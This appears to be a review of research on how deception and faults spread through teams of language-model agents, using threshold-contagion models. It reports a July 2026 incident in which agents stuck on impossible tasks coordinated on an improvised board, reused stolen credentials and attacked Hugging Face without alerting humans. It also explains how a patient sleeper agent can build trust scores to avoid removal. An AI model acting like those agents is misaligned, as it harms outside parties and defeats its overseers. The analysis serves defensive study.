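
| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary attacker, random updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up only | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
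| Patient attacker, warm-up only | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Patient attacker, warm-up and updates | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The scores usually worked well against an ordinary attacker, but frozen scores were far worse than no defence against a patient one. With GPT-OSS, the patient attacker's success rate rose from 9 to 95 per cent, because the system's instructions directed honest agents to prefer the attacker's word to that of the majority. In a threshold model, a high score makes one endorsement count as several. Continuing to update the scores repaired much of the damage, but with three of the five models the patient attacker still succeeded more often than an ordinary attacker facing no defence.

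The scheme also needs a central owner who has questions with known answers. An attacker that lies only about one rare topic would probably keep its good score.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* combines trust scores with claim checking and the isolation of unreliable agents. In a mixed team of six that answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, this combination cut the rate of false claims from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent. It also lowered the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81, and from 1.21 to 0.92 in networks with hubs. But in a team of six, a hub is only an agent with most of the links, so these figures are weak evidence about large networks.

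### A lie that outlasts the liar

In the previous experiments, honest agents could often work out the answer for themselves. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents a task that no member could solve alone. Someone had moved an object several times, each agent had seen only some of the moves, and the team had to say where the object ended up. Exactly two agents had seen the last move, and in half of the runs one of them lied.

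Yan and colleagues ran 120 such tasks with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5. Each team had five agents, one of which lied in some runs. At least three of the other four agreed on the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs when everyone was honest, and in 14.2 per cent when one agent lied. Grok's teams did the best of the three when everyone was honest and the worst when one agent lied. About half of the failures with a liar ended in agreement on the wrong place, and the rest in no agreement.

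The three agents that had not seen the last move adopted the liar's account in 71 per cent of their statements and the honest witness's in 25 per cent. In a third of the tasks, the liar invented one more move after the real last one, which made the honest report look merely out of date, so the agents were not necessarily careless to believe the liar. These tasks were also the most damaging. Under a rule requiring two endorsements, the team would have avoided the wrong answer only by giving none, because with one of the two witnesses lying, no account had two independent sources.

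In a further test with GPT-5.5, one witness left before the discussion began. The others still found the right place in 93 of 120 runs if it left without testifying, but in only 37 if it left after giving a single false report. The remaining agents kept citing that report to one another. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents with any attachment to their starting views would drift back to them once the attacker had gone, but most agents in this test had started without a view.

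Adding three observers with no evidence of their own reduced wrong majorities by 90 per cent when the observers took part in the discussion, but it also made correct majorities rarer. The observers seldom adopted either account, so they made the team more cautious but not better informed.

### Changing the number of misled agents

Almost all of these experiments have exactly one compromised agent, so they can show that one is enough but not how much a second would add. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) varied the number by giving the same false passage about the question to none, one, two or all of three agents. No agent was trying to deceive the others. The teams used Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS 120B and debated commonsense, moral and factual questions.

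For comparison, Becker and colleagues had three copies of the same model answer separately, with as many misled as in the debating teams, and took the majority answer. With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than this vote without debate, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse when the debaters also decided by vote. The teams therefore resisted one misled agent by outnumbering it rather than by persuading it. Debate helped only when most of the team was misled, by up to 24 percentage points when the team voted.

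When an honest agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer had been misled, but misled agents disagreed more often. Speaking order also mattered, unlike the order of updates in bootstrap percolation. Honest agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, and in 0 to 17 per cent when it spoke first.

When the whole team was misled and decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning caused no significant loss when the information was true. This is a much better tradeoff than that of the safety instructions in the simulated laboratory, although accuracy on test questions is a narrower measure than willingness to cooperate. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims never improved accuracy, probably because it spoke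 only after the others had answered.

On the commonsense questions, one misled agent out of three caused 25 to 28 per cent of the damage that three caused. If every agent followed the majority, one should have caused almost none, so the damage seems to rise gradually with the number of misled agents. But each additional misled agent also replaced an honest one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of another endorsement from that of a missing objection.

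To measure k in a working team, researchers would have to vary how many peers endorse a claim while the others stay silent, keeping the claim, its wording and the number of peers fixed. They would also need a comparison in which one peer repeats the endorsement several times. None of these team experiments does both. The tests on single agents come closer, but most of their peers were only text in a prompt, and the agent didn't need their work.

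## What was observed in a real incident and in software repositories

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated through a message board they had set up without permission, so they had real peers and used one another's work, unlike the agents in most experiments. On the main day of the attack, participation rose from about a fifth of the agents on the board to more than nine tenths. A threshold cascade could produce such a rise. But the agents were nearly identical and under the same pressure, so many might have joined regardless of what their peers did.

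### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received no payment except about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or how the behaviour arose in training.

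The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. This was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis. The model made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice. Some of the attacking agents had also run on this model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report.

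### How the agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where each could see traces of what others had fetched. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents could see the names of folders it created in the store, so it used a folder name to ask for help.

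Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, and agents in training had set up similar ones since May, so the idea did not depend on any one agent.

Agents with impossible tasks were much more likely to use the board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also took part more often. The agents on the board were therefore far from a random sample. Most were stuck, had time to explore, and were probably already looking for a way to cheat.

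### How the attack grew, and who declined

The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating. They wanted to know how it worked, and some thought they might find out from data on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for the platform and posted them on the board. At about 04:40 the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it.

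At that point, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part. The share began to climb quickly around 06:00, and about 100 agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. By the afternoon, nearly every agent active on the board was involved. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. About 500 of the board's 1,200 users never joined, but many were probably not active at the right time.

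Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to take part at all, after recognising another agent's uploads as malicious. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

A single objection could still stop an action. One agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Bootstrap percolation does not include vetoes of this kind. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. That agent needed no endorsements, so its threshold was effectively zero.

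### Was it a threshold cascade?

Some agents did cite their peers' conduct as a reason. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it." Its reasons were both the impossible task, a pressure that most agents on the board shared, and the example of its peers.

GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the motives that appeared in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

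| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The list also has no category for agents that took their peers' participation as a sign that joining was acceptable, which would be the closest match to an endorsement in the model. Peers may also influence an agent that doesn't mention them.

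The timing does not fit a low, fixed threshold well. Before the steep rise, a fifth of the agents on the board, which must have been dozens, were already taking part. If the others had needed only two or three participating peers and could see them all, they would have joined earlier. Someone had posted a working method that morning, and the agents may have responded to the method rather than to the number of peers using it. The threshold account could still be right if each agent read only a small part of a crowded board, or if the method's success lowered the number of peers an agent needed, as a more plausible claim did in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments.

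The incident also did not start the way bootstrap percolation assumes, with a few compromised agents among honest ones. No outside attacker compromised a first agent. About 95 per cent of the agents ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. In May, during training on an unrelated task, an agent that could not find a file had already searched Hugging Face and used a leaked login, apparently on its own initiative. Agents like these could therefore come up with at least part of the plan without being told.

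Conditions that all the agents shared mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its agents tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its coding product.

The best evidence of peer influence comes from agents that acted against their own interest. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group useful information. One recruit, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run early but agreed after others urged it to. A shared wish to pass the test does not easily explain its decision, although it had decided its own chances of passing were close to zero.

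Even in this incident, a common cause could have made the agents easy to influence. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and believes this led it to use improvised channels too. OpenAI lists three conditions behind the incident, which are the impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages from peers.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson puts more emphasis on peer influence. Anderson argues that the bad behaviour seems to have spread "memetically", as ideas spread between people, because agents reasoned that they should continue what their peers had begun. But Anderson cautions that the strength of this effect is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have helped them justify something they were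 already doing. The high share of unsolved tasks on the board supports this caution.

Anderson also distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, where something that many agents encounter changes all of them at once. The board could have worked in both ways, because a posted method was a message from a peer and also part of an environment that hundreds of agents shared.

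### Records that could separate the explanations

To tell peer influence from a common cause, an investigator needs to know what each agent had read before it joined. The investigator should compare agents with the same model and similar tasks and budgets, at about the same time. The table shows when such an agent would attack under four simplified explanations. Real agents would differ in how likely they were to attack.

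| What the agent had read | Shared pressure is enough | It needs a working method | It also needs one peer's example | It also needs three peers' example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the attack | attacks | does not | does not | does not |
| The method, with no sign of anyone using it | attacks | attacks | does not | does not |
| The method, and one peer using it | attacks | attacks | attacks | does not |
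| The method, and three peers using it | attacks | attacks | attacks | attacks |

All four explanations predict the same behavior from an agent that has seen the method and several peers using it. By the afternoon of 11 July, most agents on the board had probably seen both, so their near-unanimous participation is weak evidence about the cause. Agents that had read less provide much better evidence.

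Some of the necessary records exist. Wijk and colleagues matched many important messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how much each message changed what its reader did. They used these data to trace the agents' projects, but did not estimate how much more likely an agent was to join a project after seeing its peers join.

In one minor case, the transcripts make it possible to distinguish copying from independent invention. Two agents thought of creating a personal mailbox on the board about five hours apart, and the investigators believe that the second did not know about the first. Some hours later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and created its own. The same kind of evidence for each agent's decision to attack would help considerably in determining whether the agents copied that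 decision or reached it independently.

The transcripts have no proper comparison group. OpenAI selected them by searching for agents that had used the board or showed signs of the intrusion, which left out the tens of thousands that never found the board. If agents with equally impossible tasks had tried to attack Hugging Face without seeing the board, that would point to a common cause rather than spread between agents. With 898 tasks and tens of thousands of agents, each task must have gone to more than ten agents on average, so there should be many closely matched pairs in which one agent had read about the attack and the other had not.

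The order of events would also have to be reliable. OpenAI could not supply times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of that size could make an agent's decision appear to come before the message that prompted it.

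An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could restart copies of an agent from just before it joined and vary only what it reads: nothing, an anonymous note describing the method, or the same note with one, three or twenty peers using the method. The results would show how an agent's response changes with the number of peers when it is in the middle of real work. But OpenAI has shut down the main model and restricted access to it, so outside researchers could test at most GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

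### Where a fault could spread between code changes

Coding agents leave more orderly records, because a software repository tracks every proposed change and the files it modifies. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, used such records to study 33,105 changes that coding agents proposed in 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The points in Russo's network are changes rather than agents, and two changes are linked if they were open at the same time and modified at least one file in common.

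Russo illustrates the danger with an invented example. One change to a billing program wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period, and passes review. A second change, still open, adds a function that counts the days in a period. When the agent writing this second change updates its copy of the code, its test fails because the two functions disagree. It makes the test pass by leaving out the last day in its own function too. Reverting the first change no longer fixes the program, which still counts 30 days in March.

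Repairing the broken file may be a practical way to tell spread from a common cause. The repair fixes all the changes that fail only because they depend on that file, but the fault remains in any change that has built it into its own code.

Russo uses an epidemic model with the same crossing probability for every link. The threshold, or critical crossing probability, is again one divided by the average number of further links a fault can cross after crossing one. Suppose one large change shares a file with each of nine small ones, which share no files with one another. Half of the link ends are at the large change, where an arriving fault has eight further links to cross, and half are at small changes, where it has none. The average is four, so the threshold is 25 per cent. This threshold describes a large random network with the same mix of changes, because in this tiny one a fault can cross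 at most two links before it runs out of new changes to reach.

Most repositories had too few overlapping changes for Russo to calculate a threshold. The table shows the results for the others.

| Repositories with a threshold | Number | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 472 | 56% |
| At least 30 changes | 127 | 19% |
| At least 100 changes | 29 | 7.5% |

Thirteen repositories had thresholds below 5 per cent, and they contained 42.5 per cent of all the changes. In a random network with the same numbers of links, a fault that crossed one link in twenty would keep spreading. One coding product wrote 95.9 per cent of the changes in these repositories, so the result largely describes how people used that product.

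These thresholds measure the opportunity for spread. Russo did not observe any fault crossing a link, and nobody knows whether the real crossing probability is closer to 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Many links may carry almost no risk. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 0.35 per cent, nearly all links ran through documentation and files that control automatic testing. Counting only program code raises its threshold to about 4 per cent. The overall pattern changes less when only code counts. Ten of the thirteen repositories stay below 5 per cent, and those ten hold 41.2 per cent of the changes.

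Russo's network also ignores the order of events. Suppose changes A, B and C modify the same file, A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A closes before C opens. If faults pass only when an open change takes in newly merged code, a fault in A can reach C through B, but a fault in C cannot reach A. The network treats both directions alike. It also combines seven months of links, with up to 731 for a single change, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once. But it leaves out changes written by humans, which could provide more routes for faults to spread.

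Russo tried to measure the crossing probability by planting faults in twenty pairs of linked changes and replaying them. None of the pairs produced a usable measurement, mostly because the changes conflicted, had no suitable place for a fault, or lacked working tests. A more basic problem with the design was that a recorded change cannot respond to a failing test, which is how an agent spread the fault in the billing example. Russo therefore recommends experiments with working agents.

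The model also assumes single-exposure contagion, meaning one faulty change can be enough to infect another. This seems reasonable for merged code, because an agent that updates its copy receives the fault directly, without confirmation from a second source. A threshold of one would not apply to agents that wait for two approvals.

Shared files are only one route between agents. Coding agents posted 4,674 messages on changes they had not written, compared with 42,600 linked pairs of changes, so shared code may be the more common route. But the OpenAI agents used a software store to leave messages for one another, and a channel like that would not appear in any repository's history.

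A rise in failures during busy periods would not by itself confirm Russo's model, because overloaded reviewers could also let more faults through. Russo proposes separating the two explanations by comparing repositories with similar review capacity but different patterns of links. The agents' similarity is harder to control for. Only 698 of the 42,600 links join changes from different coding products, so two linked changes with the same fault will usually come from the same product. The second agent may have copied the fault from the first, or both may have made the same mistake independently. The fault would survive the repair of the first change in either case, so to tell which happened, an investigator would again need to know what the second agent had seen before it wrote its code.

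## What changes when agents adapt, links shift and errors are shared

The theorems assume that an agent accepts exactly when it has k endorsements and never changes its mind, that each endorsement comes from a separate source, and that links and thresholds stay fixed. Real agents violate all of these assumptions. Some violations make a cascade easier to start than the theorems predict and others make it harder, so each needs its own correction.

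### Acceptance below the threshold

Suppose an agent that needs two endorsements still accepts 1 per cent of the time when it has only one. If a compromised peer asks it 100 times and it decides independently each time, it accepts at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In the basic model, an agent with only one endorsement never accepts, however often the peer asks.

The step that fails is the count of agents that have accepted by the time t compromised agents have had their turn. For k = 2, Janson and colleagues count only agents with at least two marks. If an agent with one mark accepts with probability ε, about npεt more agents join, and the number waiting becomes

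$$a + np\varepsilon t + \frac{np^2t^2}{2} - t.$$

The new term offsets part of the −t term that drains the queue. The critical seed size falls to $(1-np\varepsilon)^2/(2np^2)$, the same value as when a share ε of the agents needed only one endorsement, and is zero once npε reaches 1. The table applies this formula to the random network of 10,000 agents with 20 peers each, where every compromised agent repeats its request to all of its peers.

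| Requests to each peer | Chance that one agent persuades a given peer | Peers it converts on average | Critical seed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, strict threshold | 0% | 0 | about 13 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 1.2 | none |
| 100 | 63% | 12.7 | none |

Six requests are enough to let a single seed take over, because they raise the chance above 5 per cent, or one in d. *Seed thresholds and degree variance in heterogeneous bootstrap percolation with growing degrees* studies networks just below this threshold.

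Repetition helps the attacker only if the agent's answers vary. Most of the models that Laustsen and colleagues tested gave nearly the same answer every time, so sending them the same request 100 times achieves little more than sending it once. An operator can get the same protection by storing each refusal and letting the agent reconsider only when a new peer endorses the request. This restores the second row of the table but not the first.

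Rare early acceptance also changes which networks are dangerous. Under a strict threshold, long-range links do little to help a spread that needs two endorsements. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) studies a ring where each agent links to the two nearest agents on either side. With k = 2, two neighbouring seeds convert the ring steadily, in n/2 rounds. If random long-range links replace the links to the second-nearest agents, the spread stops at once under a strict threshold. But if agents with one accepting neighbour occasionally accept, compromise can spread faster on the rewired network than on the original ring. In simulations with 1,000 agents, a 0.74 per cent chance of early acceptance per round was enough. By the paper's theorem, the turning point is about 1/√n, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 agents. A designer can therefore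 rely on distant links being harmless only if agents almost never accept early.

The opposite error, refusing despite k endorsements, makes a cascade harder to start. If only half the agents would ever accept with two endorsements, the quadratic term in the formula halves and the critical seed size doubles to 25.

### When agents can withdraw

The theorems assume that acceptance is permanent, but they still hold when agents can withdraw it, as long as the attack continues. Suppose every agent keeps checking its peers and withdraws whenever fewer than k of them currently endorse. If the compromised agents never withdraw, no other agent will, because the first to do so would have to lose an endorsement, which would require an earlier withdrawal.

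These results stop holding when an operator resets compromised agents. In the six-agent team with k = 2, A and B were compromised, and C, D and E then accepted the back door. If the operator resets A and B, C, D and E still keep the back door because they all link to one another, so each has two endorsements. A counts C and D, so it installs the back door again, this time as an honest agent. Of the two reset agents, only B stays clean. The same team with the same rule also has a stable state in which nobody accepts, but resetting the original attackers does not lead to it.

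If the operator now resets C and D together, the result depends on timing.

- If A and E check first, neither has any endorsements left. They withdraw, and the whole team is clean.
- If C and D check first, each still sees A and E endorsing. Both accept again, and the back door stays.
- If all agents check at the same moment, C and D accept while A and E withdraw. In the next round they swap back, and this continues forever.

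The proof that order does not matter and the guarantee that the process stops within n rounds both fail here because they rely on every endorsement staying in place.

*A sharp threshold for a modified bootstrap percolation with recovery* (Coker and Gunderson, 2015) found similar behaviour on a square grid. There, an agent accepts when two neighbours have accepted and withdraws when none have. If the accepting agents form a chequerboard, all agents switch states every round, forever. Some seeds that would fill the grid under permanent acceptance die out completely, so the basic model overestimates the spread. There is still a sharp threshold, but as the side L of the grid grows, the critical share of seeds falls like $1/\sqrt{\ln L}$ instead of $1/\ln L$. An isolated seed disappears after one round, so a spread has to start from seeds that touch at an edge or a corner, and such pairs are much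 rarer than single seeds. Because seeds recover too, the model is better suited to faults that agents can notice than to an attacker.

Order can also matter when acceptance is permanent but some agents object. *Bootstrap percolation with inhibition* (Einarsson, Lengler and colleagues, 2014) studies random networks in which some agents, once active, discourage others instead of encouraging them. An agent becomes active when its encouraging peers outnumber its discouraging ones by k. Objectors raise the critical seed size, but if they are a minority and both kinds of agent have equally many links, a seed above that size still activates nearly everyone.

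If objectors are the majority and agents update in rounds, the outcome becomes erratic, and a larger seed can produce a smaller final set of active agents. Random message delays remove this instability. The final share of active agents is then $((1-\tau)/\tau)^k$, where τ is the share of objectors, for any seed that is above the critical size and small compared with the network. With 60 per cent objectors and k = 2, about 44 per cent of agents become active.

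### Correction that arrives late

A verifier takes time to tell agents when they are wrong. If acceptance is permanent until the verifier intervenes, delay gives the cascade more time to spread. In the example with 20 seeds, a verifier that responds after five rounds has 77 agents to correct, and one that responds after nine has about 6,700.

Delay can also make the correction itself unstable. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that hold a numerical estimate, such as a risk score, and a verifier that pushes it towards the truth on the basis of old information. In the simplest case, where peers have almost no influence, the error e follows

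$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \beta\, e_{t-\delta},$$

where β is the strength of the correction and δ is its delay in rounds. Suppose the error has been 1 for some time, the delay is two rounds and β is 0.7. The next errors are 0.3, −0.4, −1.1 and −1.31. The verifier keeps pushing down after the error has gone, because it is still reacting to the time when the estimate was too high. The error then swings up to 1.56, and each swing is larger than the last. With β = 0.3, it overshoots slightly and settles.

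Itkin shows that the error dies out only if

$$\beta < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}.$$

The limit on the strength of the verifier's correction is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 (the inverse of the golden ratio) for two, and 0.28 for five, so a slower verifier has to correct more gently. If agents also move towards their peers' estimates without delay, the limit is the same or somewhat higher. If peers' messages arrive as late as the verifier's, the two influences add up, and their combined strength has to stay below the limit.

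The evidence from language models is much weaker than the mathematics. In one experiment, Itkin used software to calculate the delayed correction and prompted agents to follow it. With a correction strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, estimates swung past the truth in both directions in 96 to 100 per cent of runs for five of the six models, and in 58 per cent for the sixth. Without delay, this happened in at most 4 per cent of runs. This shows that agents can pass on an instability imposed by the software. In a second study, another copy of the language model acted as the verifier on 400 factual questions. The results did not show whether delay made the swings larger or smaller, mainly because agents often declined to answer. Itkin concludes that neither study establishes how ordinary fact-checking behaves.

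### Copies that make the same mistake

In the earlier example, an agent has 20 peers, one of them compromised, and each of the other 19 wrongly approves a bad version 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that enough of them err to reach the threshold k, together with the compromised peer, falls quickly as k rises. If all 19 are copies that approve the same bad versions, that chance is 1 per cent for any k up to 20.

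| k | Mistakes needed among 19 peers | Chance if they err independently | Chance if they err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.09% | 1% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 1% |

When errors are shared, multiplying the separate error probabilities no longer gives the right answer. For k = 2, shared errors make the agent safer, because the same mistakes fall on fewer versions. For k = 5, the calculation that assumes independent errors gives about 3 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of about 300. Shared errors therefore do the most damage to the defence that looks strongest under that assumption. This kind of failure also needs no cascade, since all the copies approve the bad version without influencing one another.

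Real models lie between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, while for human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

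A panel of models is therefore worth fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2,$$

and at this correlation no number of judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Many of these items also divided human readers, so the error rates are probably higher than for a clear-cut software fault.

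Voting does not remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

Using different model families seems an obvious remedy, but it may help little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models accept the same false claim as

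$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both err 1 per cent of the time, independent errors coincide once in 10,000 claims. With ρ = 0.25, the average they measured for written answers, the figure is about 26 in 10,000. The correlation could be different for models that err so rarely.

Gorbett and colleagues also read verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. That share rose slightly with another method of reading the activations. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than differences in family.

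Pairwise correlations do not determine how often everyone fails at once. Suppose three reviewers each err half the time. In one team, the number who err is always zero or two, and in another it is always one or three. If all the permitted combinations are equally likely, any two reviewers err independently of each other in both teams. But all three never err together in the first team, while they do so a quarter of the time in the second.

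Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the joint failure rate, which is how often every model fails the same problem. For 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 5.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The measured rate rests on only 17 such failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. When reviewers can only approve or reject, the joint failure rate limits what any threshold can achieve, because requiring more approvals does not stop a bad version that every reviewer approves.

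An operator can therefore replace the independent calculation with a test that gives all the agents the same set of known bad versions and counts how often at least k of them approve the same one. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that needs no known answers. Each agent separately judges a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two agents accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the check cannot distinguish two agents that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two that are right. Depending on the dataset, it caught 30 to 78 per cent of shared errors in written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

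### Links that form and break

A new link can let an agent reach a threshold it could not reach in the original network. In the six-agent team, F links only to E, so it can never receive two endorsements. If F also starts reading D's messages, it accepts when A and B are compromised, and the whole team installs the back door. In the July incident, agents improvised a message board that nobody had planned for. When agents add channels like this, a prediction based on the official list of links underestimates how far compromise spreads.

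Agents can also cut links, which usually limits cascades. Min and San Miguel (2023), in *Threshold cascade dynamics on coevolving networks*, simulated 100,000 agents that accept once more than a given share of their peers have. In each step, every link between an accepting and a non-accepting agent breaks with probability p. If it breaks, the non-accepting agent links to another non-accepting agent instead. With three peers per agent, a threshold of 18 per cent and 20 randomly chosen seed agents, the cascade took over the network when p was 0.2 but stayed in small, isolated clusters when p was 0.8. Rewiring also narrowed the range of network densities at which cascades could occur.

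Within that range, however, some cascades grew larger than on a fixed network, because rewiring connected small groups that had been separate. The method also requires agents to recognise which peers have accepted something bad. *Adaptive hypergraphs and the characteristic scale of higher-order contagions* (2023) finds that when agents choose poorly which groups to leave, the contagion ends up more widespread than if nobody had moved.

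Timing also matters if agents forget past endorsements. In *Threshold model of cascades in temporal networks* (2012), only contacts within a recent time window count. Two endorsements a day apart might then never count together, so the basic model would overestimate how far random faults spread. An attacker who controls two agents can get around the time window by having both endorse in the same minute.

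### Trust that a patient attacker can earn

Some defences change how much an endorsement counts instead of cutting the link. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed one against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them attack. A small model screens each message between agents. If the message looks suspicious, a jury of other agents votes on it, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The sender's own score then changes according to the verdict. In simplified form, it is

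$$T = \frac{1 + g}{1 + g + \Psi b},$$

where g is the number of safe actions so far, b is the number of unsafe ones, and Ψ is a penalty much larger than 1. When T falls below 0.3, the system removes the agent and puts a clean copy in its place.

Across four agent frameworks and five language models, DynaTrust, which forgives occasional mistakes, blocked 92.4 per cent of attacks on average. Teams completed 84.9 per cent of their harmless tasks, compared with 85.4 per cent without a defence. A stricter rule, which isolated an agent after a single failed check, blocked 94.8 per cent of attacks but cut completed tasks to 66.5 per cent. It also wrongly flagged 15.3 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2 per cent for DynaTrust.

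The same forgiveness lets a patient attacker strike repeatedly before it is removed. Suppose the penalty Ψ is 10. If an agent attacks on its first action, its score drops to 1/11 and the system removes it. After 20 safe actions, it falls below the removal threshold of 0.3 only on its fifth attack. After 100 safe actions, it does so only on its 24th. An agent that performs five safe actions before every attack is never removed. With a penalty of 100, it would need about 43 safe actions per attack to avoid removal. These figures assume that the jury recognises every attack. An attack that it misses counts as a safe action and raises the score.

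In a 100-turn trial, Li and colleagues mixed 20 attacks into an agent's normal work. The agent's trust score fell at turn 7, when it first attacked, and partly recovered between attacks. The system didn't remove the agent until turn 69. The jury could still block individual messages before then, but if it let through one irreversible harmful action, removing the agent later wouldn't help.

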